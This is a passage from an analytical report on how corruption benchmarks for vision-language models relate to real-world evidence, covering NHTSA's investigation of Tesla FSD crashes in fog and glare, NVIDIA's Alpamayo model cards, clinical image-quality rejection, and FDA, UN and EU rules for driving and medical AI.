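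Recent versions of Tesla's FSD probably contain a language model, though its role seems limited. In October 2025 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, published a description of the system, which appears in translation in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). He describes a single neural network that takes in camera images, the car's motion, audio, maps and navigation data, and outputs steering and acceleration. The network can also reason in natural language, and a smaller version of this reasoning model was already running in FSD v14.x.

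According to the enthusiast site TeslaMagz, Elluswamy later said that parts of the reasoning system were active for finding a way around roadworks and choosing a parking space, two tasks that have little to do with following a car through fog. Teslarati also reports that some reasoning features had already reached drivers.

Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that Waymo's system would look much like Tesla's if Waymo removed the part that fuses its sensor data. The comparison relies heavily on the companies' own descriptions, so it is better evidence of a shared general approach than of what runs in a particular Tesla.

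At least four of the nine crashes happened before October 2024, a year or more before Elluswamy's post. He gives no indication that those cars were running a language-based reasoning model. The six newer incidents could involve v14, and the version numbers that NHTSA has requested should show whether they do.

If the cars had no language model, the crashes are still evidence about the system around a VLM or VLA, but not evidence that the model itself fails in fog. A VLA that relies on cameras alone would receive the same washed-out images, so it would need some way to recognise them and a driver who responds in time. The crashes don't show whether it would have kept track of the vehicle ahead.

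The crashes also show that a camera-based system can fail this way without a language model. Replacing FSD's planner with a VLA wouldn't remove the problem unless the new model were better at detecting degraded images or at driving with them.

### Why nine crashes don't give a crash rate

To find out how dangerous FSD is in poor visibility, NHTSA would need to divide the number of crashes in those conditions by the distance cars drove with FSD in them. Nobody has published that distance. Nine crashes would be one every 1.1 million miles if the distance was 10 million miles, but one every 110,000 miles if it was 1 million.

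NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which will help, but it hasn't asked for mileage by weather. The mileage request starts in July 2024, so it doesn't cover the period of the fatal crash. A fair comparison would also need the crash rate of people driving similar cars themselves in the same fog.

The monthly crash counts have the same weakness. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's driver-assistance systems were involved in a record 236 reported crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more fatal crashes in November and questioned how much the public can learn from heavily redacted records. The counts could be rising because the systems are getting worse or because more people are using them for more miles.

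Carmakers file most of these reports under a standing order to tell NHTSA about certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two US senators criticise the order because it doesn't require companies to report mileage or the number of vehicles they operate. They also write that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crashes as confidential. The senators are campaigning for stricter rules, but NHTSA itself acknowledges that it hasn't adjusted the data for distance or driving conditions.

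The definition of an FSD crash varies. Tesla's published safety statistics include a crash if FSD was active in the five seconds before it. The standing order uses 30 seconds, and NHTSA's information request uses 15. If a driver takes over in fog and hits a car ten seconds later, the crash counts under NHTSA's definitions but not in Tesla's statistics.

NHTSA may never learn of some crashes. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing FSD crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting in parts of the period it studied. The senators add that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data, in which case Tesla's automatic system receives nothing.

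The defect under investigation could also make the relevant crashes harder to find in Tesla's logs. When FSD detects fog, it can record that its view is degraded, and Tesla can search for that record later. If FSD fails to detect the fog, the log may look like one from a clear day, and a search would miss the crashes that NHTSA most wants to find. This may be why NHTSA's definition also covers conditions identified after a crash or reported by customers.

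The software also keeps changing. Tesla can update its cars remotely, so the nine crashes may involve several versions of FSD, and even a well-measured crash rate could describe software that few cars still run. In a corruption benchmark, by contrast, the researcher knows which model produced each answer.

### Waymo's miles in bad weather

Waymo's robotaxis would be a natural comparison because they have lidar and radar as well as cameras. Waymo reports that its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and that its detailed maps are especially useful in poor visibility. A map can show where the lane is when fog hides the markings, but it can't show whether someone has stopped in the lane.

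By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven over 170 million miles with only passengers on board, according to Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*. They had 82% to 92% fewer crashes, depending on the type of crash, than average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, but Waymo doesn't split these figures by weather.

An overall crash figure can hide poor performance in fog. Suppose Waymo had 83% fewer crashes than human drivers in clear weather but no advantage in fog, and that 1% of its miles were foggy. If human drivers crashed at the same rate in both conditions, Waymo's overall reduction would still be about 82%.

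Even a breakdown by weather would provide little evidence about deaths in rare conditions. A type of weather that made up 1% of the 170 million miles would account for only 1.7 million. If nobody had died in that distance, the true rate could still be as high as about one death every 570,000 miles (at 95% confidence). The rate across all US driving is about one death every 80 million miles.

Tesla's records might roughly test how much radar helps in fog, because some of its older cars had radar before the company switched to cameras alone. NHTSA has asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" and requested the tests behind it. The agency considers the document particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that radar improves safety, but it doesn't show how many crashes radar would have prevented.

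### Unreadable images in clinics

Clinical systems can fail in the opposite direction by rejecting too many images. The best-known example predates report-drafting models. Nurses in Thailand screened patients using an image classifier that Google had developed to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed the screening at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*.

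The system did not grade photographs that fell below its quality standard, and in the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, which made good photographs difficult to take. Nurses were frustrated because they could read some of the rejected images themselves.

This system detected poor input and stopped, a safety step that FSD allegedly fails to take. But patients with rejected images had to see a specialist, which could mean travelling to another hospital and missing work. The researchers later changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images before deciding whether a patient needed to travel.

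The share of patients affected can be larger than the share of images rejected. If a clinic takes one photograph of each eye and refers anyone with a rejected image, a 21% rejection rate affects 21% of patients when both of a patient's images always fail together, and 38% when the two eyes fail independently. The share falls between these figures when one failure makes the other more likely but not certain.

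A rejection rate also doesn't measure how well the quality check works. To judge that, a clinic would need to know how many rejected photographs an expert could have read and how many accepted ones were too poor to use. The second number is harder to get because an accepted image produces an ordinary result, so nobody has an obvious reason to look at it again.

This problem is more serious for assistants that draft reports. If 20 out of 1,000 X-rays are unreadable and the assistant flags half of them, the hospital's log shows ten rejected images. The assistant drafts reports from the other ten, and those drafts may look like any others. Half may be too high an estimate for older general models, which on average flagged fewer than one in five badly degraded scans in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

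Huang and colleagues didn't report results for poor images separately, so we can't tell from their deployment of report drafts what the assistant wrote when the X-ray was unreadable. Hospitals could collect this data at little cost by recording whether the technician repeated the scan, whether the assistant flagged it, and how much the radiologist changed the draft. They would also need to keep the poor images, because if a technician deletes a blurred X-ray and takes another, the archive will contain only the better one.

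### Reports of harm from medical devices

The FDA collects reports of malfunctions and injuries involving medical devices. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 of these reports, from 2015 to October 2021, about devices that use machine learning. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the reported events. About 16% of the reports described harm to a patient, while most described hazards that could have caused harm.

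This is evidence that bad input causes problems in practice, but it doesn't show that blur or noise causes 82% of AI errors in medicine. Input data problems can include a failed acquisition or a missing file, and the devices were not language-model-based assistants. A scanner that stops working is also far easier to notice and report than a wrong finding that a radiologist accepts.

The FDA also can't tell from the reports how many scans each device processed, so a device with many reports may simply be widely used, or its users may be conscientious about reporting problems. A text search for "image quality" would find cases where someone had already identified the cause, but it could miss others. If an assistant missed a tumour on a blurred scan, for example, the hospital might record only a delayed diagnosis.

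### What the crashes involve and what benchmarks score

The failures that NHTSA is investigating overlap only partly with what researchers measure on corrupted images.

| What NHTSA wants to know about FSD | Closest measure in the tests on corrupted driving images |
|---|---|
| Does it recognise that its view is degraded? | Naming the corruption when asked |
| How soon does it warn the driver? | None |
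| How often does it give a false alarm? | False-alarm rate for changed explanations, which needs a clean image for comparison |
| How far away can it detect objects in fog, smoke or glare? | Accuracy on questions about objects, usually not broken down by distance |

Answer accuracy measures part of the problem in the last row. A model that can't find the vehicle ahead in a foggy picture has a problem similar to FSD's, so lower accuracy on object questions is relevant. But most benchmarks don't test whether the model raises an alarm unprompted, and DriveBench found that models acknowledged corruptions mainly when the question mentioned them.

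The more accurate of two models can make more errors without warning the driver. Suppose two models each face 1,000 foggy situations. The first makes 200 errors but warns the driver 90% of the time, whether or not it is right, so 20 errors come without a warning. The second makes 50 errors and never warns the driver. The second is more accurate, but the first could be safer if drivers respond to its warnings. However, the first also warns drivers in 720 situations where it makes no error, which could annoy them enough to undo the benefit.

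The conditions also differ from those in the benchmarks. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the car's equipment can deal with, such as ordinary rain (wipers) and darkness (headlights). The conditions NHTSA lists as concerns are glare, fog and airborne dust. A benchmark average that weights random pixel noise the same as glare therefore represents these crashes poorly. Mammen and colleagues' glare test looks more relevant.

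Tests that add glare to images with software might not capture the effect of one of Tesla's remedies. The company says "direct photon counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. If this means the system uses raw sensor readings, as the name suggests, researchers can't test it by adding a white spot to a processed image. They would have to point the real camera at a bright light or simulate the sensor.

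NHTSA has asked Tesla for the available video of each crash, the planned path and the record of any alerts. If those videos became public, researchers could run current VLMs on the final 30 seconds and measure when each model first recognises the poor visibility and when it first detects the vehicle ahead. They would also need recordings of uneventful drives in similar fog, because crash videos alone can't show how often a model would give a false alarm.

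## What driving developers and regulators cite

Researchers often present corruption benchmarks as a step towards safe deployment. If developers and regulators rely on them, the benchmarks should appear in documents about the safety and performance of deployed systems.

A search of seven documents for "corruption", "perturbation", "robustness" and the names of benchmarks such as DriveBench and ImageNet-C found none of these terms in the main text. Three of the documents are from NVIDIA: the model cards *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) and *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), and a fact page about the Alpamayo models. The other four are from the US regulator NHTSA: the record closing its first investigation of Tesla's FSD, the record opening its second, its July request to Tesla, and *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), which is about international rules.

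This doesn't show that NVIDIA's engineers or NHTSA's investigators never use such benchmarks. The check also didn't cover the safety documents of Waymo, Wayve, Li Auto or XPENG. For the international rules and technical standards, the question here is what kind of evidence they call for, not whether a benchmark is named somewhere in the full text.

### What NVIDIA publishes about its models

Employees of two developers have published image-corruption studies. *Lost in Fog* has two authors, both employed by NVIDIA, and the study by Mammen and colleagues includes two Mercedes-Benz employees among its authors. These research papers show that people inside the companies take the problem seriously, but they don't show that either company used the results to approve a product.

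A model card is the developer's own summary of a model's design, training data and performance. The card for Alpamayo 1.5 gives three main results:

- a score of 74.2 on LingoQA, a set of driving questions created by the British developer Wayve
- a closed-loop score of 0.81 on 910 scenarios reconstructed from real drives
- an open-loop path error of 1.11 metres on 937 difficult samples, taking the best of six paths

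NVIDIA does cite question answering, but on ordinary images. The company says its evaluation data includes difficult weather and lighting, but the text of the card gives no separate score for these conditions. If 5% of the scenarios were foggy and fog halved the model's score in them, the overall score would fall by only 2.5%.

The card wasn't prepared very carefully. It lists improvements over a version without reasoning, such as a 35% lower rate of leaving the road, followed by the note "TODO: update the number when have 10B model." These improvements may therefore describe an earlier, smaller model.

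The fact page gives different results for the same model: 1.37 in closed-loop tests and 0.916 metres in open-loop tests. NVIDIA attributes the figures of 910 scenarios and 937 samples to a third-party write-up, although both are in its own card. The newer results probably come from different test sets or a different scoring method, so comparing 0.81 with 1.37 could wrongly suggest that the model had improved a lot.

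The card lists LingoQA as training data. It also lists DriveLM, which supplied DriveBench's questions, and NuScenes-QA, which supplied one of Mammen and colleagues' question sets. On that set, Alpamayo 1.5 had the highest accuracy on clean images of the five models they tested. Even if the training data doesn't include the test questions, familiarity with their format and usual answers would help a model score well.

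NVIDIA's figures compare only two models, so they give limited evidence on whether question answering and driving improve together. From Alpamayo 1.5 to Alpamayo 2 Super, the LingoQA score rose from 74.2 to 79.2, the highest of the 37 models NVIDIA tested. The open-loop error fell by half a centimetre, and the gain in the closed-loop score was within the margin of error. A developer that looked only at the LingoQA score would have expected a bigger improvement in driving.

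NVIDIA also runs a public contest that measures how long models can drive in reconstructed scenes without at-fault incidents, such as collisions or leaving the road. This measure is much closer to what passengers care about, but the contest would still need to report results for bad weather separately.

### Reasoning text as safety evidence

On its fact page, NVIDIA presents the models' written explanations as evidence for safety engineers. It says the explanations support the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, and help diagnose whether a failure came from perception, reasoning or the planned path.

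This works only if the explanation reflects what produced the path. Manalu and colleagues found that deleting Alpamayo 1.5's explanation moved its path about as much as rewording it did, so an engineer could easily blame the wrong component. If the model detects and mentions a parked truck but its action expert still plans a path into the truck, the explanation would help by ruling out a detection failure. But a wrong explanation that had no influence on the path would lead the engineer to look for a reasoning error that didn't matter.

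The text Alpamayo R1 generates is also a poor guide to image quality. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that the model described the lane ahead as clear with essentially the same confidence whether the images were clean or corrupted. They write that ISO/PAS 8800 and similar frameworks need to address the uncertain link between a model's explanation and the path it plans. Their position is more cautious than the one on their employer's fact page.

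### Tesla's public claims

In its July request, NHTSA quotes 15 public statements about FSD, mostly by Tesla or Elon Musk, and asks whether each fits the system's intended and demonstrated capabilities. Several concern poor visibility. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla replied to a video of a drive in poor visibility by writing that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

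A video of one successful drive is very weak evidence. At 95% confidence, one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95% on similar drives. The driver also filmed the road from inside the cabin, so viewers don't see what the car's own cameras recorded.

Tesla wrote that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange situation, however rare. That is about 206 million miles a day, presumably most of it with people driving. Those miles can supply examples of rare events for training, but they don't show how FSD handles such events.

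Waymo also emphasises miles driven, but it publishes comparisons with human crash rates, which are much better evidence. It supplements these with closed-loop simulation and checks on each planned path.

### What the rules ask for

Most rules for automated driving leave the choice of evidence largely to the manufacturer. The last column of the table is an assessment of how a question-answering score could form part of that evidence.

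| Rules | Legal force | Main evidence or standard | Possible role of a question-answering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Not yet adopted; will bind countries that apply it | Safety management, safety case, monitoring in use | Supporting evidence in the safety case |
| UN global technical regulation | Takes effect through national rules | The same, plus simulation, track and road tests | Supporting evidence in the safety case |
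| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding in the EU | Approval by an authority before sale | Not sufficient by itself |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Binding | Safety at least equal to careful, competent human drivers | Not sufficient by itself |
| US vehicle defect law | Binding | Crash records, tests and internal analyses that NHTSA requests | Relevant if it concerns the alleged defect |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | Analysis of hazards and how the developer controls them | Help in finding hazards |

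The UN forum for vehicle rules approved the regulation on driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives the impression that it is already in place.

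The second UN text, the global technical regulation, is for countries that joined a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that manufacturers must describe the weather and lighting in which their system is meant to operate, then justify its safety with simulation, track tests and real-world tests. The draft sets no numerical thresholds, including for fog.

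The main document is the safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. A manufacturer might claim, for example, that its car always drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. Supporting evidence could include how reliably the car recognises fog, how it brakes on a foggy test track, and how cars already in use have performed in fog. A question-answering test could help show that the manufacturer had looked for conditions in which its model misses other vehicles, but not that the car stops in time.

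Sidley also notes that, under the draft, manufacturers are expected to show that their simulations are credible. A regulator applying the same principle to corruption software would ask whether its artificial fog resembles real fog. A manufacturer would have difficulty showing that it does, because Agnihotri and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.349 between street-scene models' scores in artificial fog and in real fog.

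In session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that both texts rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This flexibility lets a manufacturer choose tests that suit its system, but also tests that make the system look better than it is. The regulator therefore needs enough expertise to notice which conditions are missing.

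China's representative said in January that her country's regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. These could include particular weather tests, but she gave no examples. Her statement also concerned automated driving, whereas XPENG's supervised system is a form of driver assistance.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities in the EU approve fully automated vehicles. An authority has to approve the vehicle before sale, so a developer's own benchmark score can't replace that approval. The UK's standard of a careful and competent driver is even harder to compare with a benchmark score, because such a driver slows down in fog and a question-answering test doesn't measure that.

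The UN has separate rules for driver control assistance systems, in which a person remains responsible for driving. The text published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, notes that such systems may not recognise certain environmental conditions and that the driver is expected to stay in control at all times. A driver can compensate for a system that doesn't recognise fog only by noticing the problem in time, so the warning matters a great deal in the Tesla case.

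### US rules and future guidance

Sidley notes that the United States has no federal regulation specifically for automated driving systems. Its ordinary vehicle safety standards are binding, but manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of waiting for approval. The UN's technical regulation wouldn't change this automatically, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy it into its own rules.

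US federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective. A corruption benchmark would fit that requirement better than a safety case does, because anyone can repeat a test with fixed images and a fixed pass mark. However, a repeatable score is a poor basis for a safety standard if nobody knows how it relates to crashes.

NHTSA is also preparing new guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods, and NHTSA opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 that is due to run for a year. Researchers who think corruption tests should have a formal role could argue for one in the consultation, though guidance wouldn't require anyone to run the tests.

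### Whether standards "mandate" robustness

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj write that ISO 21448 and NHTSA guidelines "mandate robustness to operational design domain conditions", which makes the paper's image corruptions directly relevant to certification. They don't cite a clause of either to support this.

NHTSA's guidance is not binding, and ISO standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer requires them, so "mandate" is too strong a word for either. A carmaker's contracts may still require it to follow ISO 21448 even where the law does not.

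ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design isn't good enough for the situation. Sun glare, for example, can hide a pedestrian from a working camera. A corruption test could help engineers find such hazards, but that doesn't mean the standard requires a certain level of performance on the test.

The phrase "operational design domain" also limits the claim, because a car that isn't designed to operate in fog mainly has to recognise fog and respond safely. Priyadershi and Frtunikj similarly warn in their introduction about systems that degrade silently outside their intended conditions. Their main measures, path error and changes in the explanation, don't show whether the model recognises that it should stop driving.

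### The evidence in the Tesla investigation

NHTSA based its case on nine crashes. It learned of seven from reports under its standing order or from the media, and of two from Tesla. It also used Tesla's analysis of the crashes, documents about the switch to using only cameras, and Tesla's public statements.

In its July request, NHTSA asks for a much wider range of tests, and Tesla has to answer or face civil penalties. For example, NHTSA wants to know the maximum distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where conditions vary in severity, it asks for physical measures such as visibility range or fog density, so a benchmark result for "severity 3" would be of little use.

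NHTSA comes close to asking for a corruption benchmark in one request, which covers the two detectors meant to recognise degraded vision. It asks how many training, validation and test examples for each detector contain fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asks for the threshold at which each detector triggers and ten random examples of each condition that triggers it. With this information, the agency could check whether a good overall detection rate hides poor results in a single condition, such as dust.

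A VLM's score on DriveBench still wouldn't answer any of this, because the request is about the detectors Tesla built for its own cars.

NHTSA also asks how Tesla defines "regressions", a performance measure that appears often in the company's internal documents. In software, a regression is usually something a new version does worse than an old one. If Tesla tracks regressions separately for fog and glare, it may already have the kind of comparison between versions that corruption benchmarks are supposed to provide.

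For each relevant update, Tesla has to give both the expected and the actual reduction in crash rate, which is a demanding test of any laboratory measure. If an update improved the detector's score by 20% but had no measurable effect on crashes, the score might be measuring the wrong thing, or there might be too few crashes to show an effect.

In its investigation, NHTSA asks Tesla for all tests, studies and simulations that may relate to the alleged defect, including planned ones. If Tesla has tested FSD on artificially degraded images, it would have to disclose the results.

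### The case for screening

The best argument for using corruption benchmarks in driving is that they can help developers decide where to look for problems. In its model cards, NVIDIA recommends repeatedly testing both individual components and the whole system before deployment. A question-answering test can be one of the early component tests, done well before the model goes into a car.

Such tests are useful for comparing versions of a model. Suppose two versions answer the same 1,000 questions about foggy images, and exactly one of them is right on 100 questions. The difference in accuracy then has a 95% margin of error of only about 2 percentage points. A developer could run this test after every update, whereas simulated driving under many corruptions might take a couple of weeks per model.

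Corruption benchmarks can also help find hazards and decide what data to collect. Based on their results, Priyadershi and Frtunikj recommend more training data with heavy noise and low light, and more examples of stop signals and of following other vehicles. This seems a sensible use of a corruption study, because a wrong guess wastes some data collection but doesn't put an unsafe car on the road.

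The same study shows why a screening test needs a clear definition of failure. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that 21.4% of clips failed under three or more of the eight perturbations, which would give engineers about 430 clips to examine, but they don't define failure for this figure. It can't mean exceeding their usual 5-metre deviation threshold, because the average clip did that under 3.5 perturbations. If only 21.4% of clips had exceeded the threshold under three or more perturbations, the average could have been at most 3.3.

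A screening test is less useful the more often it misses a real problem. Suppose a developer is considering 20 weather and camera conditions, five of which make the car drive worse. A question-answering test correctly flags four of the five and wrongly flags three harmless conditions. The developer then simulates seven conditions instead of 20, but misses one that makes the car drive worse.

That trade-off is worthwhile only if the developer keeps testing rather than treating the other 13 conditions as safe. Simulating four of those 13 at random would give it a 31% chance of finding the missed condition and bring the total to only 11 simulations. These numbers are invented because nobody has published real ones for driving VLMs.

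Some misses are likely because a model can register an obstacle and still plan a path into it, as Alpamayo 1.5 did in Cercola and colleagues' simulator tests.

### Why a score is weak evidence for approval

Approval needs much stronger evidence than screening because people can get hurt if a regulator approves an unsafe system, whereas a false alarm in screening only wastes some of the engineers' time.

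Priyadershi and Frtunikj overstate their noise results by offering them as a "direct formula for deployment risk assessment". Their formula adds about 0.05 metres of average path error for every 10 units of noise. An average increase of 0.1 metres could mean that every path is 10 centimetres worse, which would rarely matter, or that 1% of paths are 10 metres worse and the rest are unchanged, which could be disastrous.

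A benchmark score would become less informative if regulatory approval depended on it. The formulas for artificial fog and glare are public and simple, so a developer could add these effects to its training images and raise its score without improving much in real fog. Even if regulators kept the test images secret, a developer could still train on the same type of artificial fog. Scores on photographs of real fog would be harder to inflate.

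The strength of a corruption can also depend on details that benchmark papers often leave out, such as whether noise is added before or after an image is resized. Alpamayo 1.5 receives images of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels and shrinks them to 320 by 576. If the resizing averages neighbouring pixels, it combines about 11 of them into one and reduces random noise by a factor of about 3.4. Noise with a strength of 70 added before resizing would then fall to about 21, so adding the same noise after resizing would be a far harsher test.

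For fog, researchers could make the results more useful by stating severity as visibility. A common definition of visibility is the distance at which an object keeps only 5% of its contrast. In uniform fog with visibility V, the contrast that remains at distance d is approximately

remaining contrast = e^(−3d/V)

In fog with 100-metre visibility, a car 10 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast, one 50 metres away keeps 22%, and one 100 metres away keeps 5%. Mammen and colleagues' simulated fog, at an opacity of 0.6, leaves 40% at every distance. Real fog with 100-metre visibility leaves 40% only at about 31 metres. Their test therefore removes too much contrast from nearer objects and too little from farther ones, which a fast car most needs to detect early.

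A test with realistic distances could report how many metres away a model first detects a stationary car at each level of visibility, which is almost exactly what NHTSA asks Tesla for. Engineers could compare that distance with the car's stopping distance, though the test would still measure only perception.

Developers would also have to test the models that production vehicles will run. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with smaller models distilled from Alpamayo around late 2026 or early 2027. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether these smaller models are as robust as Alpamayo. A smaller model could learn to match Alpamayo on clear days and still do much worse in fog, especially if few of its training examples were foggy.

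## What clinical developers and regulators cite

Rules for clinical AI come closer to recommending corruption tests than rules for automated driving do. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is the US FDA's draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before they sell an AI device. In it, the FDA warns that image classifiers may be sensitive to rotation, changes in light and random noise, which are much like the artifacts Cheng and colleagues tested.

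The warning takes up only a few lines in an appendix on performance validation. FDA raises it while discussing how much a device's output varies between repeated measurements, and gives the example of an app that checks skin lesions with a phone camera. The sections on data, validation and monitoring don't name MediMeta-C or any other corruption benchmark. As with the driving documents, this omission doesn't show that FDA's reviewers never see such tests.

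The guidance is also still a draft, almost two years after FDA published it. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version only as a second-tier priority. It is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The final version will still consist of recommendations, and manufacturers will be able to use other methods that satisfy the law.

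### What FDA asks about images

At its most general, FDA asks manufacturers to assess, in as much depth as the risk warrants, how well a model performs under "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use". A patient moving during a scan is one such change. But the agency lets the manufacturer choose the test, and the manufacturer could degrade images with software, collect poor scans from hospitals or argue that the risk is too low to need either.

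The draft is much more specific about differences between hospitals. It says manufacturers should describe the equipment and imaging protocols used to collect their test data, and report results separately for different equipment. The test images should generally come from hospitals that didn't supply training data, and FDA suggests that at least three sites in different parts of the United States may be appropriate.

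A model can learn to recognise a scanner instead of a disease. Suppose a hospital scans most of its cancer patients on one machine, which leaves a faint grain in its images. A model trained there could use the grain as a sign of cancer and do well on new patients from the same hospital. If a researcher then added noise that hid the grain, accuracy would fall, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the noise had hidden the tumours. Testing the model on images from other hospitals would show that it had relied on the grain.

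FDA also wants the device's labelling to list compatible scanners and acceptable imaging protocols. This list is similar to a driving system's operational design domain. A manufacturer could, for example, exclude X-rays from portable machines, and would then have less reason to test on them. Patients who need portable X-rays are often too ill to go to the imaging department, and clinicians would have to read their images without the device.

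In the section on monitoring devices after sale, FDA uses "corruption" to mean faults in the data pipeline, such as missing values and duplicate records. A blurred X-ray could be a valid file and pass every check for these faults.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It directs the European Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring robustness, but doesn't prescribe an image-corruption test.

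### When a device refuses to read an image

FDA's best advice on image quality concerns devices that reject poor images. If the rejected images are the difficult cases, rejecting them makes the device look more accurate than it is. FDA illustrates this with two imaginary skin-disease apps that use the same diagnostic model, one of which rejects many more photographs. The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

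Suppose 200 people have the disease. The model detects 90% of the 150 cases with easy photographs and half of the 50 with difficult ones. App A rejects 40 of the difficult photographs, while app B rejects none.

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs rejected | 40 | 0 |
| Cases detected | 140 | 160 |
| Sensitivity on accepted photographs | 87.5% | 80% |
| Sensitivity if rejections count as misses | 70% | 80% |

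App A has the better score on accepted photographs but detects 20 fewer cases. The FDA therefore recommends reporting how many images the device rejects and recalculating its accuracy with every rejected image counted as an error. It also recommends examining the rejected images to check that they aren't merely difficult.

The recalculation, which counts rejected images as errors, is deliberately harsh, because a rejected photograph can be retaken, and the second may be better. Google's system rejected 21% of images in the Thai eye clinics, so the recalculation would have reduced an accuracy of 90% on the accepted images to 71%.

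Examining the rejected images doesn't show how many unreadable ones the device accepted. A corruption test would help, because the researcher knows which images have lost information and can count how many of those the device accepts. The test would need to include smooth-looking scans with missing detail, which FDA researchers have warned about, as well as obviously grainy ones.

### Which software counts as a device

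These recommendations apply only to software that US law treats as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four criteria. One criterion is that the software must not be intended to "acquire, process or analyze a medical image" (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026).

The FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria in January 2026 in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. According to the law firm McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*, the main change is a more relaxed view of the criterion about supporting clinicians or giving them recommendations. The agency can't relax the exclusion of image analysis in the same way because Congress wrote it into the law.

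In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey quotes the Harvard researcher Bill Lotter, who expects the guidance to have little effect on traditional radiology AI because software that analyses images directly is still a device. He sees possible openings for language models, such as software that works only from a radiologist's written report, if it meets the other criteria.

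A language model that reads radiology reports rather than scans could avoid FDA review and still depend on image quality. Suppose a radiologist misses a small tumour on a blurred scan, and the model then uses the report to recommend no follow-up. The model never received the scan, so it couldn't be tested on corrupted images. To find the problem, someone would have to test the whole process, from scan to recommendation.

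The exemption also covers only support for professionals. McDermott notes that FDA's separate policies for software that advises patients and caregivers remain in place.

### Devices that use foundation models

The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of them used generative AI, which creates new text or images. Even so, radiologists in Huang and colleagues' study worked from generative AI drafts during live care in American hospitals.

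*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, describes an apparent counterexample. In December 2025, FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that includes a language model and follows up with patients between visits. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. If the protocol makes the medical decisions, FDA may not count the product as a generative AI device, which would reconcile the two accounts.

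In September 2026, the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which marks suspected abnormalities on X-rays. The product uses a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks), according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). It is reportedly one of the first chest X-ray products built on a foundation model to be cleared (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026). The clearance is consistent with the spokesperson's statement because the software marks findings instead of writing a report.

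DeepHealth used the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That clearance doesn't indicate how well the software reads poor-quality X-rays. The amount a company publishes is also not a reliable measure of how thoroughly it tested its device. It may have tested on thousands of poor images and kept the results confidential, or published a detailed summary of tests on good images only.

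Several companies are developing tools that draft whole reports. Aidoc's is meant to cover more than 100 findings on chest X-rays, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026). Harrison.ai announced a similar product in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). Both companies received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which can speed up the agency's review but doesn't allow them to sell the products and isn't evidence that the drafts are reliable.

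This comparison doesn't cover the model card for Google's MedGemma or the system cards and health-product pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These may include image-quality limits that no regulator has published.

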